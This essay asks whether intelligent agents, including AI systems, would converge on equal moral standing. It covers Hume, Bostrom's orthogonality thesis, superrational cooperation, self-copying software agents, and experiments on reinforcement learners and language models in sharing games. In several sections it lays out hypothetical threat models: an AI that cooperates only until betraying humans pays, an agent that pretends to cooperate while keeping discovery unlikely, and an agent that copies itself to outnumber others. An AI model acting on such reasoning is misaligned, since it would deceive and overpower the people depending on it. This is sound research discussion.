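*Morality as Cooperation Part I* claims that any intelligent agent should be able to follow a chain of reasoning from first principles to many moral truths. The reasoning starts with a group of agents who have different aims and can negotiate. They all gain if they cooperate, but each can also gain at the others' expense. To secure the benefits of cooperation, they need a moral code, a set of rules that limits what each may do to pursue its aims.

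Each agent first judges particular acts by how they affect it. For example, it might benefit from the death of a competitor but be harmed by the death of a trading partner. It then generalises to simple rules about kinds of acts. Finally, it applies a test from Kant and asks what would happen if everyone were allowed to act the same way. If this would hinder agents in general, the code forbids the act. Agents who still disagree about the details negotiate.

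The code that is supposed to result lets each agent pursue its own aims as far as this is compatible with others pursuing theirs. It includes liberty, honesty, property rights, bans on harming others and some means of enforcement, but again not equal shares. If the group makes decisions through a hierarchy, the code also includes respect for authority.

The argument depends mostly on Kant's test. Before that step, each agent has considered only its own interests, and it is not clear why it should now care what would happen if everyone did the same. The essay's practical answer is that others are more likely to accept a code that benefits them. That gives an agent a good reason to care as long as it needs their acceptance.

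Even an agent that accepts only rules it would be willing for everyone to follow may accept unequal ones. For example, "Whoever can seize the surplus may keep it" applies to everyone alike, and an agent that expects to be the strongest might be happy for everyone to follow it. To exclude this rule, the agent would have to consider it from every member's position and give each position the same weight. But giving each position the same weight already assumes that members have equal standing, as the veil of ignorance does, so it cannot establish that they do.

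According to *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, the derivation fails if there is only one agent, if the group splits into factions that deal mainly with their own members, or if some agents are much more powerful than others or don't need anyone else. A country that conquers its neighbour gains land, factories and workers, whereas a person who kills someone doesn't gain the victim's abilities. The essay suggests limiting imbalances of power through restrictions on private force, redistributive taxes and one vote per person. Equality then protects cooperation, much as levelling does, and agents would have to maintain it deliberately.

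### Projection, population and conquest

People who try to imagine aliens can easily end up imagining humans. Critch replies that he is asking which norms a civilisation needs to function at all, not guessing what aliens happen to like. He also recommends looking for answers that conflict with human intuition. One of his more tentative examples is that it would be "good" to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally.

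In a comment on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a civilisation that might not need a norm against stealing. He regularly stops AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back the resources he gave them. He suggested that a civilisation might work the same way, with countless agents serving one central superintelligence. Such a civilisation might regard taking things without permission as good, since asking wastes time, or might never think of it as a moral issue.

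Critch questioned whether something that is constantly interrupted is a separate agent or just part of a larger one. He also said he had chosen stealing as an example because of his earlier work on boundaries, not because humans care about it. This is a fair defence of his definition, but it makes agreement on equality less likely. If the coding agents are only parts of a larger agent, dividing resources among them is no more a moral question than deciding how much fertiliser to put on each field. Such a civilisation could still try to predict what others would say about fair shares, but it would have no experience of rival claims.

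The answer also depends on the population. One reader who had lived in Paris most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. When he put the question to Google's Gemini, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Another commenter argued that weighting the population by the resources its members control would give more influence to bacteria and to single agents that had consumed their home planets.

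Critch suggests making the choice of population less arbitrary by starting with any wide mixture of minds, asking what mixture each would choose, averaging their answers, and repeating. He thinks "stealing is bad" would probably remain the Schelling answer throughout.

A commenter objected that the averaging could favour minds that consider only themselves. Suppose half the mixture consists of minds of type A, who would count both types equally, and half of minds of type B, who would count only B. A's share falls from 50% to 25% after one round and to 12.5% after two. It keeps shrinking towards zero because A gives weight to B and gets none back. Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and do valuable things. That may be true, but the averaging does not reward success, so he would need to add a rule that does.

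Some civilisations might spread by conquest and come to make up most of the population. If two civilisations have 10 units each, and one conquers the other in a war that destroys 6, the winner ends up with 14, a gain of 4. Critch accepts that invasions probably happen but argues that they would still be "bad", because civilisations belong to larger groups, and a norm of invasion harms those groups as stealing harms a town. He gives a similar answer about peoples who forbid stealing at home and praise raids on outsiders, though he suspects that stealing from one's own group would count as worse.

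This reply works if there is a larger group whose members still need one another. A conqueror that has absorbed all its rivals no longer belongs to such a group. It could still work out what a wide population of civilisations would have said about invasion, but it would not need their cooperation and they could not punish it.

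## Would an agent much stronger than the others accept equal terms?

A conqueror that no longer needs anyone's cooperation is an extreme case of a problem Hume discussed in *Of Justice*. He imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duties of justice toward them. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He wrote that our dealings with them would not be a society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

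Hume thought that people observe rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and that the rules spread from families to societies, and then to groups of societies, as people found it useful to deal with outsiders. If so, the rules could also stop covering outsiders who were no longer useful. *Hume on Resentment* explains that true society, in this account, includes only those who are roughly equal and whose interests help to shape its conventions. Weak creatures are excluded even if they can reason.

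Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples they colonised had tempted them to imagine that those peoples were in it too, and to treat them without justice or even humanity. A strong party can therefore be too quick to conclude that it is strong enough to ignore justice.

Contractarian ethics has the same problem. If moral rules are terms that self-interested parties accept for mutual benefit, those parties have no reason to offer terms to anyone who can neither help nor harm them. Animals, and people too ill to produce anything others want, would have to rely on kindness.

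### How much the stronger party would concede

An agent can have reason to refuse equal terms even if it isn't overwhelmingly stronger than the others. Suppose A and B can produce 10 units together, while A can produce 6 alone and B nothing. An equal split would give A 5, so A does better alone. If they instead split only the 4 units gained by working together, as most of the bargaining rules recommend when both value every unit equally, A gets 8 and B gets 2.

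In general, A loses nothing by accepting half of the total only if B's help adds at least as much as A could produce alone.

| A alone | A and B together | Half of the total | Would A accept half? | Equal division of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Yes | 6 and 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | No | 8 and 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | 502 | No | 1,002 and 2 |

In the last row, B contributes as much as in the second row but gets 2 units, about 0.2% of the total. It gets even that much only because it is free to withhold its help. If A could use 1 unit to force B to work, or to build a machine that did B's job, A would keep the remaining 1,003 and B would get nothing.

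### Following a norm and valuing it

A might still accept half if it valued equality for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues against inferring that a very intelligent agent would do so from the fact that wisdom and concern for others tend to go together in humans. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use this skill to promote equality, count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi.

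Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective moral truths. He argues that even if equality is right, and anyone who fully understood this would want to act on it, an agent could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

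However, the thesis is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't show that strong agents would probably be indifferent to equality, and designers might succeed in building one that cares about it. In his 2024 paper on the cosmic host, Bostrom notes that nobody yet understands how AI systems come to have goals their designers didn't intend, so he allows that nearly all such systems might have similar goals, though those goals need not be egalitarian.

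An agent's acceptance of a norm is instrumental if it follows the norm because doing so serves its other goals, and final if it values the norm for its own sake. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as following the norm serves those other goals. Suppose an equal split gives A 5 units. One version of A cares only about units, while another also values an equal outcome as much as 4 units, so the equal split is worth 9 units to it.

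| A's best alternative | A cares only about units | A also values equality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | Accepts equal terms | Accepts equal terms |
| 8 units | Refuses | Accepts equal terms |
| 20 units | Refuses | Refuses |

The first version gives up equality as soon as something else serves its goals better. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with humans because that gets it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would turn on humans at once. Its earlier good behaviour would not have been evidence that it cared about them.

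The second version withstands larger temptations, but valuing equality protects the weak against every temptation only if the strong agent would not trade equality for any number of units. An agent that can gain a great deal by dropping a norm has to value the norm very highly to keep it.

An agent might also deliberately turn its instrumental reasons into final ones. Bostrom points out that an agent can miss good deals if others don't trust it, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. If B helps A now, for example, A will later be able to produce 20 units alone, but without that help it will produce only 8. B will help only if A binds itself to hand over half of the 20. A gains by agreeing, since it keeps 10 units instead of 8. Once A has the new goal, it also has a reason to protect that goal from later changes, because it is more likely to keep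 its promises if it still wants to.

This works only if B can reliably inspect A's goals and the two make the deal while A still needs B. It also makes A value keeping its promises rather than equality. A would gain by promising any amount below 12 units, so if B had settled for 3, A would give B 3.

### Reasons for a selfish agent to hold back

A selfish agent may be unsure how strong it is. Suppose A can try to take all ten units from B by force. If it succeeds, it loses 1 unit in the fight and keeps 9, but if B turns out to be stronger, A gets nothing. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of success, the attempt is worth 6.3 units on average, so A would accept an agreement that gave it 8 units but refuse one that gave it 5. It would prefer the equal split only if it put its chance of success below 5/9, or about 56%. Uncertainty therefore supports equal terms between agents who might be about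 equally strong. It supports only milder restraint by an agent that is probably stronger, such as settling for 8 units instead of trying to take all ten.

An agent that doesn't know how strong it is has a reason to accept equal terms, but better information can remove that reason. Bostrom compares a civilisation that doesn't yet know its own situation to someone behind a veil of ignorance. It may serve its own interests by doing roughly what morality requires, but this may stop being true once it knows more. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, suggests that civilisations might conceal their strength partly to keep everyone uncertain, since the strongest would learn its position if they all advertised their strength.

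Agent A might know it is stronger than agent B but still expect to meet someone stronger than itself. Suppose A would gain 5 units by taking everything instead of half, and there is a 1% chance that a stronger agent, C, will later punish it for this. The threat deters A only if A would lose more than 500 units from the punishment. The loss might be that large if C could destroy A. But C must also be able to find out what A did, and must care. By the orthogonality thesis, C could have almost any goal, so it might be indifferent to B or even prefer A to be ruthless. And if C punishes only those who leave the weak with less than 2 units, A can safely keep 8 of the 10 units.

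Bostrom adds that a superintelligent agent might think it quite likely that it is in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. This could give it reasons for restraint, but they would depend on what it guesses the simulation is for. He says we don't yet fully understand how agents would reason strategically when they are unsure whether others like them exist.

The weak can also combine, as foragers do against a bully. If A has a strength of 6 and faces ten agents with a strength of 1 each, any seven of them can defeat it. But A can offer four of them good terms to stay out, and then exploit the other six. The six may offer one of the four a better deal to join them, so A is never entirely safe. A has to treat some of the weak well, but it has to treat all ten equally only if they stay united and insist on it. If A's strength grows beyond 10, even all ten together can't stop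 it.

Divisions among the strong can help the weak. Hume thought that men everywhere were strong enough together to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually break up this alliance and gain a share in the rights of society. The weak could not do the same against a single powerful agent, because it has no alliance to break up.

Reputation gives an agent a reason to behave well towards one partner if others will hear about it. Suppose A gains 3 units by cheating B and would lose 20 units of future business if anyone found out. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below 15%, and a very capable agent might be good at keeping it that low. Oesterheld notes that where cooperation depends on how others will react, an agent that can save something by only pretending to cooperate has an incentive to pretend. A also needs a reputation only for keeping to its terms, even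 if they are unequal. Partners with no better option will still deal with an agent known for always giving the 2 units it promised.

### Cooperating with similar reasoners elsewhere

Superrational cooperation is supposed to give an agent a reason to be generous even if nobody nearby can reward or punish it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the idea with a game, which Oesterheld simplifies. Twenty people who reason in very similar ways each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gives each of the others $2, while a defector gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting. But the players get only $5 each if they all defect, and $38 each if they all cooperate. A player who is confident that the others reason the same way can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, and so should cooperate.

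Oesterheld applies this reasoning to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many similar reasoners who can never meet. An agent that wants more digits of pi calculated anywhere could promote the values of others in its own region, and take that choice as evidence that agents elsewhere are calculating digits of pi. Those agents need not be the ones it helped.

The sacrifice has to be worth it given how closely the agents' choices are related. If an agent gives up s units to provide b units to another, and the other faces the same choice, Oesterheld's condition for cooperating is

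b > s / (p − q)

where p is the chance that the other cooperates if the agent does, and q is the chance that it cooperates if the agent does not. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, an agent should give up 3 units only if this provides the other with more than 5.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, advisers to an advanced civilisation recommend destroying a primitive one it has encountered and taking its resources. Superrationality gives the advanced civilisation a reason to refuse. Stronger civilisations are probably reasoning about similar cases in similar ways, so they are more likely to spare it if it spares those weaker than itself.

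This argument weakens once the civilisations know where they rank. The strongest has nobody above it to fear, so it has no such reason to spare the others. The second strongest can foresee that it will get no mercy, so it has no such reason to spare those below it, and the same reasoning continues down the ranking. The strongest would still show restraint if it had committed to doing so before learning its rank, or if it were "updateless", meaning it follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew its position. This resembles the veil of ignorance, except that the agent adopts it to serve its own goals. An agent that is strongest only in its own region can still benefit from what equally strong agents do elsewhere.

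The argument also makes large assumptions. The agent must care about consequences in places it can never reach, work out what other agents there value, and be able to promote those values. It must also accept a disputed decision theory. Many decision theorists think an agent has no reason to cooperate when doing so cannot cause others to cooperate. Oesterheld concedes that no test could settle this, because the dispute is about the results of choices that nobody made. He also thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, where there are fewer agents and ordinary incentives account for most cooperation.

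If an agent accepts all this, it may come close to giving others equal standing. Oesterheld considers agents in identical situations whose choices are perfectly correlated. Each should help a randomly chosen other whenever this does more for the other's goals than the same effort would do for its own, so it gives its own goals no priority over anyone else's.

When agents are unequal, Oesterheld looks for terms that give every participant the same gain. He points out that a millionaire who weighted a beggar's preferences equally with her own would spend half of her resources on them and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Suppose one party has 90 units, the other has 10, and cooperation adds 20. Dividing the total equally would give each 60, leaving the richer party 30 worse off. Equal gains would leave them with 100 and 20. But Oesterheld thinks gains should probably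 be proportional to what each set of values contributes, which would leave them with 108 and 12.

Some agents would get nothing, because an agent can exclude everybody who doesn't cooperate superrationally without giving superrational agents a reason to exclude it. Many humans might be among those excluded. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and some of those who cooperated did so for reasons other than superrationality. Those humans would have to hope that some of the cooperating agents happened to care about them.

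Oesterheld also imagines the game with 20 sadists, who receive hours of torturing a slave instead of money. If their choices are similar enough, they should cooperate, because each would get more hours. They could divide these hours equally among themselves without giving any weight to their victims' interests.

### When one party can copy itself

A software agent could gain an advantage under equal shares by copying itself, even if it started no stronger than the others. Suppose two agents split 12 units equally, so each has 6. If one makes two exact copies of itself and all four agents receive equal shares, each gets 3. The original and its copies then hold 9 units, and the other agent holds 3. With ten copies, they would hold 11 and the other agent would hold 1.

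The other agent can also copy itself. If making a copy uses half a unit, neither side gains by making one more or one fewer once both have made five. Each side then receives 6 units, as it did at the start, but has used 2.5 of them to make copies. The norm was meant to prevent conflict over shares, but here it leads both sides into a race that uses up 5 of the 12 units.

Outnumbering a strong agent gives weaker agents little protection if it can copy itself. An agent facing ten opponents could quickly make ten copies, which would want exactly what it wants and so need no persuading to join its side. Humans can have children, but children take years to grow up and have aims of their own.

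One answer is to fix each line's share on some date, so that copies have to divide what their original had. The line that makes two copies keeps 6 units, and its three members get 2 each. Nobody then gains by copying. But each of the three has only a third of what the other agent has, although equal standing requires their interests to count as much as that agent's. It would seem unfair to give a child less because its parents had many children, and a copy that can suffer might have the same complaint.

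Another possibility is to count goals instead of individuals. Bostrom suggests that where software agents can copy themselves and swap memories, it may sometimes make more sense to distinguish them by their final values than by their bodies or memories. If this were used as a rule for dividing resources, which Bostrom did not propose, an agent and its exact copies would count once, and the split would return to 6 and 6. However, a copy might make a trivial change to its goal in order to count separately. The rule would also give two strangers who happened to have the same goal a single share between them.

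Dividing gains in proportion to the resources each side contributes, as Oesterheld favours, also removes the incentive to make copies, because copies bring no new resources. But that rule gives up equality between individuals, so the strong get more from the start. A rule that counts individuals protects the weak, but only until someone can manufacture individuals.

Any limit on copying would also need enforcement, and an agent might run copies on hardware that nobody else could inspect. Hume raised a similar objection to equal possessions, arguing that people differ in skill and diligence, so their possessions would soon become unequal again and someone would have to watch for every new inequality and punish it. He expected an authority with that much power to become tyrannical. If the enforcer is the strongest party, it needs its own reason to accept equal terms.

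### A model of competing norms for AI systems

Strength can also come from a tool that only some people have. *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2019) presents an early model of a population in which people could adopt AI systems that made decisions for them. In each encounter, two players each chose one of four actions, and their choices determined both payoffs. Encounters created value on average. Players without AI saw a distorted version of the payoffs. AI systems had access to the true payoffs and could also predict what a player without AI would do, but not what another AI system would do. Players tended to imitate others who were doing better, but those who adopted AI gave up an amount equal to a quarter of the average payoff in a population without it.

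Each system followed one of four norms. Some played an equilibrium of the true game. Selfish systems did the same against other AI systems, but against a person without AI they chose whatever was best for their owner. Utilitarian systems maximised the two players' combined payoff. The fourth norm, which Fernandes and colleagues call "human conscious", required a system to track whether the people it had faced had done at least as well as they would have against another human. If they had not, it chose an action that benefited its current human opponent. No system followed a norm of equal shares, which Fernandes and colleagues say is often unavailable.

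When all four types competed, the population started with 90% of players without AI and ended with 54% using selfish systems and 46% using none. Selfish adopters had an average payoff of 370 and the others had −104, compared with 149 in a population without AI. The Gini coefficient rose to about 0.88, from 0.17 without AI. Early adopters gained so much at the others' expense that the others could no longer afford to adopt.

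Fernandes and colleagues also tested each type separately.

| Type of AI available | Share who adopt it | Payoff without AI | Payoff with AI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| Equilibrium | 60% | 38 | 229 | 0.38 |
| Selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 | 0.70 |
| Human conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarian, by choice | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| Utilitarian, for everyone | 100% | – | 378 | 0.08 |

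The population's average payoff is highest when everyone uses utilitarian AI, although selfish AI earns its owners even more when only a quarter of people have it. But nobody adopts utilitarian AI freely, because it often acts against its owner's interests. Human-conscious AI is the only type that people adopt by choice and that leaves both groups better off than without AI. It loses to selfish AI when both are available, so Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it would need outside regulation.

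The results depend on strong simplifications, including the assumption that AI systems know exactly what everybody wants. But one variation separates the effect of strength from the effect of norms. When AI was free, everybody adopted it, and about 89% ended up with selfish systems. The average payoff was about 150, almost the same as without AI, and the Gini coefficient settled at about 0.14. The systems were as selfish as before, but hardly anybody was left without AI for them to exploit.

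Giving everyone the same AI does not always benefit them equally, though. Fernandes and colleagues also modeled two groups whose members cooperated among themselves and defected against outsiders, and gave both groups AI that reduced their mistakes. Groups of equal size gained equally, but when one group was larger, its members gained more.

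## What do present AI systems do when they share and cooperate?

Fernandes and colleagues gave each of their AI systems its norm by hand, so their model can't show which norm a system would arrive at by itself. Two kinds of existing system give some evidence on that. Reinforcement learners start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. If they come to share equally, they have rediscovered the norm in a limited sense, since they had nobody to copy it from. Language models that share equally may only be imitating people, because they were trained on a huge amount of human writing, including moral philosophy and accounts of the games researchers test them on.

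### Fair splits from trial and error

Most research on fairness among reinforcement learners uses a method called Q-learning, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, explain and survey. A Q-learner keeps a score for every action it could take in every situation. The score estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking that action. After each round, the learner updates the score of the action it just took:

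new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, so old experience influences a learner for longer when α is low. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. If α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and an action with a score of 20 earns 5 units and leads to a situation where the best score is 30, the action's new score is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 30), or 21.2.

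In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners play the ultimatum game for about 100 million rounds. With the sum scaled to ten units, the proposer could offer 3, 5 or 8, and the responder could set its minimum at 3, 5 or 8. The learners chose based only on both players' moves in the previous round, apart from occasional random moves. When they retained past experience for longer (α = 0.1) and gave future rewards a high weight (γ = 0.9), most pairs settled on offering and requiring 5. Nearly all the others settled on 3.

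The learners reached this result in two phases. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they gave up choices that often led to failed deals or poor payoffs, such as requiring 8 or offering 8. After that, the responder's demands decided the outcome. If the responder would accept 3, the proposer eventually learned that it could offer 3. The responder might then try requiring 5, but it lost 3 units each time the proposer didn't raise its offer. Some proposers raised their offer to 5, and those pairs stayed at 5. In other pairs, the responder gave up first, and the pair stayed at 3.

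The future matters because a responder that gives up 3 units now to get 5 in every later round comes out ahead only if γ is above 3/5. When γ was 0.1, responders had no reason to hold out, and the pairs settled on low offers. Memory matters because a learner with α = 0.9 keeps only a tenth of an old score at each update, so a single unusual round can wipe out what it had learned. Pairs of such learners did not reliably settle on equal terms, even when γ was high.

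The result was much the same whether the players alternated roles, kept them, or had them assigned at random. It also held for 50 players arranged in a line, who played with their neighbours. Zheng and colleagues conclude in their review that a player's own interest in long-term reward is enough to produce fairness, without reputation or any other outside influence. They add that other models of learning might reproduce the patterns, and that few experiments have tested whether people learn this way.

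### How much the designer decides

The players in *Decoding fairness* could choose only 3, 5 or 8 units, and 5 was exactly half. Some of the equality may come from these options, because the early rewards favour the middle one whether or not it is an equal split. At the start, when both players pick each option equally often, a proposer who offers 3 succeeds a third of the time and averages 2.33 units, compared with 3.33 for offering 5 and 2 for offering 8. If the middle option were 4, it would average 4 units, and if it were 6, it would average 2.67, so either would still do better than 3 or 8.

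The size of the low offer also mattered. When it was 1 unit, equal offers took over almost completely, but when it was 4.5, low offers were about as common as equal ones. This fits the calculation above, because holding out for 5 instead of 4.5 is worth a lost round only if γ is above 0.9, and γ was exactly 0.9. So these learners resist very unequal terms much better than slightly unequal ones, which also happened in the evolutionary models.

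Learners that can choose any amount have less reason to stop at half. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) let a large population of learners offer and require whatever they liked. The learners did well once enough of them agreed on a division, whatever it was. De Jong and colleagues could steer them towards a human division by adding players that always followed a fixed example. They also had to change the learning rule, because learners whose deals kept failing got no useful feedback. Under the new rule, proposers in that position offered more and responders asked for less. Letting the learners drop partners who treated them badly made agreement much easier to reach, but the agreed division wasn't necessarily equal.

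A designer can also reward equality directly. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), both players got a bonus whenever their payoffs were equal, and a weight set how much this bonus counted relative to their own units. About 85% of offers were equal without the bonus, and nearly all were when it was large enough.

Responders reacted less predictably. When the bonus had a moderate weight, most of them lowered the minimum they would accept from 5 to 3. The proposers were already offering 5 to earn the bonus, so the responders gained nothing by requiring it. If one of these responders then met a proposer rewarded only for units, it would probably get 3 until it learned to refuse such offers again.

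When the bonus for equal payoffs was the players' only reward, responders required 3, 5 and 8 about equally often. Requiring 8 made an offer of 5 fail, which left both players with nothing, but they still got the bonus because their payoffs were equal. The agents therefore had no incentive to avoid destroying the whole ten units.

### What language models give away

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by humans, and developers then train them further by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Both stages can teach a model that an equal split is fair. No experiment on a finished model can fully remove this influence, but experiments can show how stable the model's sharing behaviour is and what changes it.

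In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models released between late 2023 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They worded the task in ten neutral ways and repeated each wording ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas humans give away about 28% on average. When the models departed from an equal split, they more often gave away the larger share than kept it, although Qwen 2.5 was more inclined to keep it.

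Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Short, neutral prompts changed little. The longer ones that DeepSeek and xAI had written for their own products made several other models more generous. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an equal split whatever the amount or currency, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". If a model's choices rested on reasoning about why equal division is fair, the currency's name should not affect them.

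It is also unclear what the models were giving up. A person who hands over $5 can no longer spend it, but a model could never have spent it. The models may have divided the money equally because that was the safest thing to write, one of several possible explanations that Einwiller and colleagues mention.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a preprint covering 25 models and 38 games, is the most recent large comparison. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, compared with a human average of about 40%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

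Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41% of the resource in the Nash demand game. These demands are modest, but a player that has reasoned its way to equal shares should ask for half. If two players both demand 41%, they leave 18% unclaimed, and either could have taken more without harming the other.

If models arrived at cooperation by reasoning, those of similar ability should cooperate at similar rates, whoever made them. Affonso found that models resembled one another in games of coordination and competition. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its size, generation or capacity for reasoning. Over time, the rate fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cooperation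 therefore looks much more like a product of each company's training than a conclusion that capable reasoners share.

There is some reason to be cautious about the exact figures. The nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the 16 others also played against one another. So the models at the two ends of the range did not face the same opponents. The trial counts for the two parts of the study also add up to more than the stated total.

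A model's behaviour in the last round may indicate whether it values cooperation in itself or cooperates to get something later. The models knew that each game had ten rounds, so nobody could punish them for defecting in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, whereas humans typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final value for the Claude models, but acknowledges that they may not have been inclined to work backwards from the end of the game.

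Groups of models can also develop conventions among themselves. Affonso cites simulations by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) in which populations of language models did this in a way that resembled human norms. A convention that forms between models need not come from their training text, so these experiments are a better test of rediscovery than asking one model for its opinion. But conventions can be arbitrary, so an experiment would be evidence that models converge on equality only if they could have settled on an unequal rule and seldom did.

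### More reasoning, less giving?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether models share more or less when they reason first. They compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. In each pair, one model answers more or less directly and the other works through intermediate steps first. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public goods game, groups of four could contribute to a pot that was doubled and then split equally.

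| Model | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
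| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The dictator game is the most direct test of equal sharing, because low cooperation in the other two games can still leave everyone equally badly off. All four reasoning models gave away less than their non-reasoning counterparts, which made their splits less equal and closer to those humans make. In the other games, the size of reasoning's effect depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, and DeepSeek V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning.

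With four players and a pot that doubles, each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor, so a model that is trying to earn points and does the arithmetic has reason to contribute less. In repeated games, though, this lowers the group's earnings. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players had earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players had earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players by free-riding on their contributions.

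Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it reasoned in 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Such a step gives the model a new instruction as well as more time to think, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to reasoning.

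The results in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) support the same conclusion, with one exception. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group where they couldn't. Contributions to each group were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for.

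| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Rounds contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

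Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model. But within o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning differed, contributions rose with effort. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance, and so may the figure for o1-preview. Still, if reasoning itself made models selfish, o3-mini should have contributed less as effort increased.

The models also enforced cooperation differently from humans. In the human experiment this one copied, people punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. Levelling requires somebody to accept a loss to oppose a person who takes too much, and these models showed little sign of doing that. Li and Shirado's results were more mixed. When GPT-4o saw one player treat another badly, it paid to punish the offender 98% of the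 time, and o1 did so 59% of the time.

There is little evidence from newer models of a general link between reasoning and selfishness. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without it differed by half a percentage point. The clear drop in cooperation among early reasoning models may have come from their training, such as rewards for correct answers to mathematical problems, rather than from longer reasoning.

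More reasoning moved the models of 2024 and early 2025 further from equality in most tests and made little difference in two later models. It did not clearly bring models closer to an equal split in any test. This is what we would expect if reasoning serves whatever goal a model takes from its prompt or training. The Caltech students in Agranov and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly when they could see who was weak. These results are hard to extend to far more capable agents, because the newest models studied are from early 2026 and a reasoner can discover little in single-shot games except that keeping the money earns more.

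### Whose lives count for more

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to testing equal standing than experiments on dividing points do. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model to choose between outcomes, fit utilities to its choices, and derive exchange rates between goods. A model indifferent between saving one person from country A and ten from country B, for instance, would have an exchange rate of one life from A to ten from B. They report that models available by early 2025 put unequal weights on the lives of different people, although the same models would presumably endorse human equality if asked directly.

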